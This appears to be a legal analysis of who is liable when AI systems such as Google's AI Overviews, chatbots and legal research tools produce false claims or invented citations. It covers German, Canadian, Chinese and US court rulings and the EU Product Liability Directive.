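Courts have begun to hold companies responsible for what their AI systems write, but they disagree about why and to what extent. A Munich court ordered Google to stop showing false claims about two publishers, although that ruling is not final. Courts in the US and China rejected claims for compensation against chatbot companies. Lawyers are responsible for invented citations they file, regardless of any promises made about their software. A new EU directive should help people injured by faulty software, but not those who lose only money or their reputation.

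### The publishers and the scam

In January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam", which Google's search box had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It listed features of the supposed scam, such as luring customers into subscriptions and switching company names, and included advice on what to do about it.

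The first source it linked to was a law firm's article warning about a different company. The article did not mention the publisher, and none of the linked pages connected the two businesses. The search had returned a page about the wrong company, and the model then made unsupported claims by confusing the two.

The publisher and a company it owns complained to Google by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February a search still produced a very similar overview. Two weeks later, Google asked for more information. The overview eventually changed, and a later version warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

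On 28 May, the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making most of these claims (case 26 O 869/26). The order is an interim injunction, a quick provisional remedy, and each breach can cost Google up to €250,000. The publishers received no damages and did not have to prove that Google was at fault.

They did have to prove what the overviews had said, which can be difficult when the system writes new text for every search. Google would not confirm that the overviews had appeared. The court accepted emails with copies of the overviews attached and a printout of a results page. Someone who hears about a false answer only from a customer may have no such evidence.

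### Why the court treated the overview as Google's own statement

German law distinguishes between those who cause a violation directly and those who only contribute to it. Search engines normally count as contributors. Under earlier rulings of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, a search engine must act against a linked page only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. Google argued that the same rule should protect its overviews.

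| Google's argument | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| Google only displays other people's information | The overview had its own wording and structure, and made claims that none of the linked pages made |
| Search engines cannot be expected to check what they find | Google could at least compare its own text with the pages behind it |
| Readers can follow the links, and know not to trust AI blindly | The chance to check a false statement does not release whoever made it from liability |
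| Google has to act only on obvious violations | That would leave some victims with nobody to sue |
| The text no longer appears | It could come back, and Google had made no binding promise to prevent that |

The court gave the most weight to the claims that were not in the linked pages. If Google had displayed only links, the law firm's article would probably not have appeared as evidence against a publisher it never mentioned. The connection existed only in the overview, and only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms, so the statement had to be Google's.

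Someone defamed by a web page can sue whoever published it. The publishers could not sue the law firm, because its article made no false claim about them. If Google also had to act only on violations that were obvious at first glance, nobody would have to correct a false claim that takes investigation to disprove.

The links do let people check the overview, which makes Google's point about readers stronger than it looks. But the court compared the overview to a newspaper headline, which can be unlawful even if the article corrects it. The overview was complete and understandable on its own, and nothing in it warned that it might be unreliable. The judges also noted that an overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. The citation experiments described earlier support the judges, because links raised people's trust in AI answers and few people opened them.

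The court also explained why the older search engine rulings did not apply. Those rulings protected search engines partly because nobody could use the internet without them. People can do without an overview, since the links below it already let them find things. Google said at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered no evidence for this.

Because the court classed some of the accusations as opinions, it also had to consider Google's freedom of expression. The judges gave this less weight than they would have given a human critic's, since an algorithm had produced the opinion and nobody at Google had formed it. In their view, an opinion based on false facts deserved even less protection.

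### Support from a source may not be enough

Under the judgment, removing every unsupported claim would not have been enough for Google to avoid liability. Google argued that some accusations, such as demanding payment from customers who had already paid, matched complaints on review sites. The court replied that anonymous reviews did not prove the accusations. Because the accusations could seriously damage the publishers' reputation, Google had to show that they were probably true, and it had not done so.

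Google also could not argue that it had merely passed the reviews on, because putting the complaints into its own words made them its own statements. These sentences might well have passed a groundedness check, but Google would still have lost. The result might have been different if the overview had quoted a review and named the site, but the court did not decide that.

The publishers lost on two points. The court refused to ban the statement that they worked with a particular debt collector, because it was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google, and the publishers had not shown that it was false. The court also refused to ban a statement that appeared in neither overview and that readers could at most infer. Google had to pay 80% of the court costs.

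The judges said a company might have to check its output only after someone complains, but they did not need to decide this because the publishers had complained twice. Once notified, Google had to compare the overview with its sources even if the error was not obvious. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison of recent rulings, suggests that this duty may matter more to search companies than whose statement it was. That seems right, because comparing the overview with the law firm's article, one of its sources, would have exposed the mix-up in February.

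Google has said it will appeal, as Connor (2026) reports in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*. The company told The Decoder that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", not how AI Overviews work in general (*Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*). No appeal ruling appears to have been published by early December 2026.

### The Berlin judgment

On 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court reached a different result about the same product. A perfume company had sought an injunction under trademark and unfair competition law, objecting that AI Overviews and Google's AI Mode listed cheap imitations of its perfumes, with links to the sellers. LG Berlin II (2026) refused the injunction (case 52 O 62/26 eV).

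In the Berlin case, the company objected to Google using its brand names at all, wherever the information came from. Nobody accused the AI of inventing anything. The sellers existed, their websites compared their products with the famous perfumes, and the AI text summarised those comparisons.

Trademark liability depends on whether a business uses a brand name in its own commercial communication, for example to promote something it sells. The court found that Google did not, because users would not think a search engine was selling the perfumes. The unfair competition claim failed because a perfume company and a search engine do not compete.

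The outcomes therefore differ mostly because the legal questions were different. A company can make a statement about a brand without using the brand's name to sell anything. For example, a newspaper that falsely reports that a perfume causes burns has made a defamatory statement, but it hasn't used the name to sell perfume. If an AI Overview invented the same claim, the Berlin ruling on trademark use would not prevent the perfume company from suing over the falsehood.

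But the two courts also disagreed about the product itself. In deciding the trademark question, the Berlin judges found that Google had not adopted the text as its own. In their view, a reasonably attentive user sees the overview as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to write its own content, even if the AI does not refer to its sources. They also found that Google had no decisive influence on the content, whereas the Munich judges had held Google responsible because only Google could influence the algorithms.

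Lawyers disagree about how serious this conflict is. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) argues that the rulings do not necessarily contradict each other. It says both courts asked whether the output looked like a search result or like the provider's own statement, and that the text in the Munich case went further beyond its sources than the text in the Berlin case. Grünecker sees "markedly different views" of a search engine's role and finds the Berlin approach more realistic. The firm worries that treating every generated answer as the provider's own would encourage companies to block too much.

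Both readings are partly right. The outcomes are compatible, but the two descriptions of what users expect conflict, and an appeal court that accepted the Berlin description would have trouble upholding all of the Munich reasoning. The strongest part of that reasoning would probably survive, because even a user who sees the overview as a summary of search results expects its content to come from those results, and the accusation against the publishers was not in them.

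Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on liability. He cites a Frankfurt court that accepted liability in principle under competition law, a Hamburg court that applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication, and a higher court in Hamm that imposed a similar duty under unfair competition law. He omits Berlin, so it seems premature to call this convergence. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which may give the first authoritative answer.

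### Courts outside Germany

The best-known chatbot case comes from Canada. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days, but it linked to a page stating that the airline did not give the discount after travel.

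In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found that the airline had negligently misrepresented its policy and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. Like the Munich court, it did not accept that a link to the correct information removed liability.

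The Air Canada case is weaker evidence about RAG than people often assume. The airline did not explain how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An employee may have scripted the false answer, which would make it a source error. The principle that a business is responsible for the information on its website applies whatever the technology, but other courts do not have to follow a small-claims tribunal's decision.

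The Hangzhou Internet Court in China ruled for the provider. A user had asked a chatbot about a university and challenged the false information it gave about the campus. The chatbot insisted it was right and offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. The user sued the provider for 9,999 yuan.

The court dismissed the claim. It held that an AI system cannot make a promise on its own behalf, and that the company had not made the promise either. It declined to apply strict product liability, under which a maker pays for damage caused by a defect even if it was not careless. It treated the chatbot as a service, so the user had to show fault, harm and a causal link between them. The company had warned users about errors and taken reasonable steps to improve accuracy, and the user had not proved a loss. The court reportedly counted retrieval-augmented generation among those steps, but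 it is unclear from public accounts whether the chatbot retrieved anything for this answer.

In the US, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had generated a response for a journalist stating that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling money. The lawsuit did not mention him. ChatGPT summarised the complaint correctly when the journalist pasted in text from it. After he supplied a link instead, ChatGPT first returned a message that it could not open the link, then invented the contents without retrieving anything.

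In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. It found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken ChatGPT's accusation against Walters as fact, because the journalist had seen ChatGPT's warnings, quickly established that the accusation was false and never published it. The court also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent and had suffered no loss.

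A pending American case about AI Overviews is a closer comparison with Munich. Wolf River Electric sued Google in a Minnesota state court (*Summons*, 2025). According to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*, the company complains about an overview stating that the state's attorney general had sued it, and says that none of the linked sites reported this. *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (Mealey's, 2026) describes what appears to be the same dispute, in which the company claimed over $24 million in damages. A federal judge sent the case back to the state court because Google had tried to move it to federal court too late.

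In July 2026, a judge also refused to end a defamation suit that the activist Robby Starbuck brought against Google over false statements by its AI, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports. The decision lets the case continue but does not make Google liable.

| Case | Did the system retrieve documents? | What the claimant wanted | Result |
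|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | Yes | An order to stop | Mostly granted, appeal announced |
| Berlin | Yes | An order to stop using brand names | Refused |
| *Moffatt* | Not established, and perhaps no language model | Compensation | C$650.88 |
| Hangzhou | Not established for this answer | Compensation | Dismissed |
| *Walters* | No | Compensation | Dismissed |
| Wolf River Electric | Yes, according to the complaint | Compensation | Undecided |

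These outcomes differ partly because the claimants sought different remedies. The publishers in Munich asked a court to stop a false statement, for which German law does not require fault. Walters and the Chinese user sought money, and neither could show a loss. A claimant who had lost a contract over a false answer would be in a much stronger position, so their defeats do not show that AI companies are generally protected.

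### When is it careless not to check?

Where compensation depends on fault, courts will have to decide what a careful provider does about unsupported claims. American lawyers sometimes use a formula that the judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose one answer in 100,000 falsely accuses a business of fraud and causes an average loss of €10,000. The expected loss is 10 cents per answer, and a checker that catches 80% of these accusations would reduce that by 8 cents. If the checker cost a tenth of a cent per answer, a provider that didn't use it would look careless.

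These figures are invented, and B also has to include the harm from false alarms, such as readers losing money because the checker wrongly suppressed a warning about a real scam. Still, the formula shows why retrieval can weaken a provider's defence. The company that ran ChatGPT without documents could say it had nothing to compare the answer with, but a company that has just retrieved the documents can make the comparison at little cost, as the Munich judges pointed out.

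Warnings may also protect a provider less when its system supplies sources, because a link beside an accusation gives readers more reason to believe the accusation. The journalist in the *Walters* case, by contrast, had seen a ChatGPT message that it could not open the link. No final ruling has tested this argument.

### Lawyers who trusted the tool

Courts have been much more consistent about professionals. A lawyer who signs a document is responsible to the court for its contents, even if they used AI to write or check it.

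In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in a lawyer's opening brief were fabricated. The lawyer said he had written the drafts himself, improved them with ChatGPT and run them through other AI tools to check for errors. He had not read the final text before filing. The court fined him $10,000 and said that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file, wherever it came from.

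The tools he trusted to check the brief missed the fabrications. The opposing lawyers missed them too, so the court refused to award their legal fees. Nothing in the case suggests that the tools searched a legal database, so it provides little evidence of how well a RAG checker works. The same rule would have applied even if they had searched one.

*Lacey v. State Farm* (2025) involved tools closer to RAG. Lawyers from two firms filed a brief in a federal case in California after one of them had prepared an outline with CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini. The first two are legal research products that draw on real case law. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Nobody at either firm had checked the citations. The special master, a lawyer the court had appointed to handle disputes in the case, ordered the firms to pay $31,100.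 He wrote that the brief had nearly persuaded him before he looked up the decisions it cited.

His order did not establish which of the three tools generated the fake cases. This made no difference to the lawyers' responsibility, but it would matter a great deal if they wanted to recover the money from a vendor. They would also have to overcome the terms of the vendor's contract, since software companies commonly limit their liability and tell users to verify the output. A firm that bought a tool because its maker promised hallucination-free citations could argue that the promise was misleading, but it would have to explain why it did not look up the cases.

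These sanctions mostly concern invented cases and quotations. Courts have always dealt with misgrounded citations too, but those can be hard to distinguish from aggressive advocacy. Lawyers may therefore face fewer sanctions for them, even if the errors harm clients just as much.

There is no comparable line of rulings on doctors. A court would probably ask whether a careful doctor would have accepted the AI's answer in the circumstances. A doctor who followed an unsupported dose that any reference book contradicts would look negligent. Missing one invented sentence in a 30-page summary might not look negligent, especially if the hospital had allowed only two minutes to read it. In that case, the hospital would be the more natural defendant.

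### What the new Product Liability Directive covers

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to bring the new Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 into national law. It will apply to products that reach the market after that date, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The maker of a defective product must compensate people injured by it, even if the maker was not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

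The directive covers only some kinds of harm:

| What happens after a wrong answer | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A patient takes the wrong dose and suffers an injury | Yes, if a defect in the system caused it |
| Someone develops a medically recognised psychological illness | Yes, on the same condition |
| Someone follows faulty instructions and destroys their family photos | Yes, because private data counts |
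| An applicant misses a deadline and loses her benefits | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A publisher loses customers over a false accusation | No, and companies cannot claim in any case |
| An authority wrongly refuses someone asylum | No, the refusal itself is not a kind of damage it covers |

The directive therefore does not cover most of the harm to fundamental rights described earlier. People can still rely on other national laws, such as those on negligence, defamation or the liability of public authorities, but they will usually have to prove fault or meet other demanding conditions. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

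Even for injuries, it is uncertain whether an unsupported claim counts as a defect. The directive's introductory text excludes information itself, such as the content of e-books and media files. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly under the old rules. An Austrian newspaper had printed a health tip telling readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader followed it and hurt herself. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

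An AI provider could argue that a wrong dose is information, like the horseradish tip. The patient could reply that the newspaper worked as intended and printed a human author's mistake, whereas the dose assistant is software that malfunctioned. The patient's argument seems stronger for a tool sold to calculate or look up doses than for a general search engine. It is weaker still if the system accurately repeated an error in a medical guideline, because the software then did what it was supposed to do.

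If courts accept that argument, several rules will help claimants. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence once the claimant presents a plausible case, and may presume a defect if the maker refuses. It can also presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems could count as such requirements once they apply. A provider that never measured unsupported claims might then find it hard to defend its product.

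More than one company can be liable for the same injury. The maker of the complete system is liable, and the maker of a defective component, such as the language model, can be liable too. A hospital that substantially modifies the system outside the original maker's control can take on the maker's liability. A pharmacist's failure to notice the wrong dose does not reduce what the maker owes the patient, although the patient's own carelessness can.

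### Who answers for which error?

The applicant appealed late, on day 45, because a case handler told her she had 60 days. She does not know whether that number came from an old leaflet, a rule about another benefit or the model, and she should not have to find out before complaining. The office gave her the answer, so it is the obvious first defendant. If national law allows, it can also accept her late appeal, which is the remedy she most needs.

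The cause of the error matters when the office tries to pass on the cost. If staff left the old leaflet in the knowledge base, the office has little basis for a claim against the software company. If the search returned the right rule and the assistant still wrote "60 days", the office can seek compensation from the software company, which may in turn seek it from the company that made the model. Each claim will depend on the contracts between the parties and on the evidence in the system's logs.

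The table shows who could be liable for each kind of error. "Settled" means courts have consistently applied the rule. "Decided" means one court or tribunal has reached this result, and others may not follow it. The Munich ruling can also still be appealed. Unmarked entries are inferences from general legal principles. They include the model maker's liability, because the directive makes companies liable for defective components but does not establish that an unsupported claim is a defect.

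| Where the error enters | Model maker | System provider | Document owner | Deployer | Professional user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A document is wrong or outdated | Unlikely | Possible if the system restates a damaging claim in its own words (decided: Munich) | Likely if it published a damaging falsehood, less so for an old leaflet | Likely if it manages the knowledge base | Lawyers must check the current law (settled) |
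| Someone plants a false document | Unlikely | Possible if its defences were poor | Likely if the owner planted it | Possible if it let outsiders add documents | Lawyers must check what they file (settled) |
| The search returns the wrong document | Unlikely | Likely | No | Possible if its own changes caused the failure | Lawyers must check that the source applies (settled) |
| The model adds a claim or merges two subjects | Possible | Likely if it presents the answer to the public (decided: Munich) | No, if it never made the claim (decided: Munich) | Likely if it gives customers the answer (decided: *Moffatt*, for a chatbot of unknown design) | Lawyers answer for invented authorities (settled) |
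| A real source does not support the claim citing it | Possible | Likely | No | Likely if it passes the answer on | Lawyers must read the source (settled) |
| A reviewer misses the error | Unlikely | Possible if the design hides the retrieved passage | No | Likely if it gave the reviewer too little time or training | Settled for lawyers, likely for doctors who were careless |
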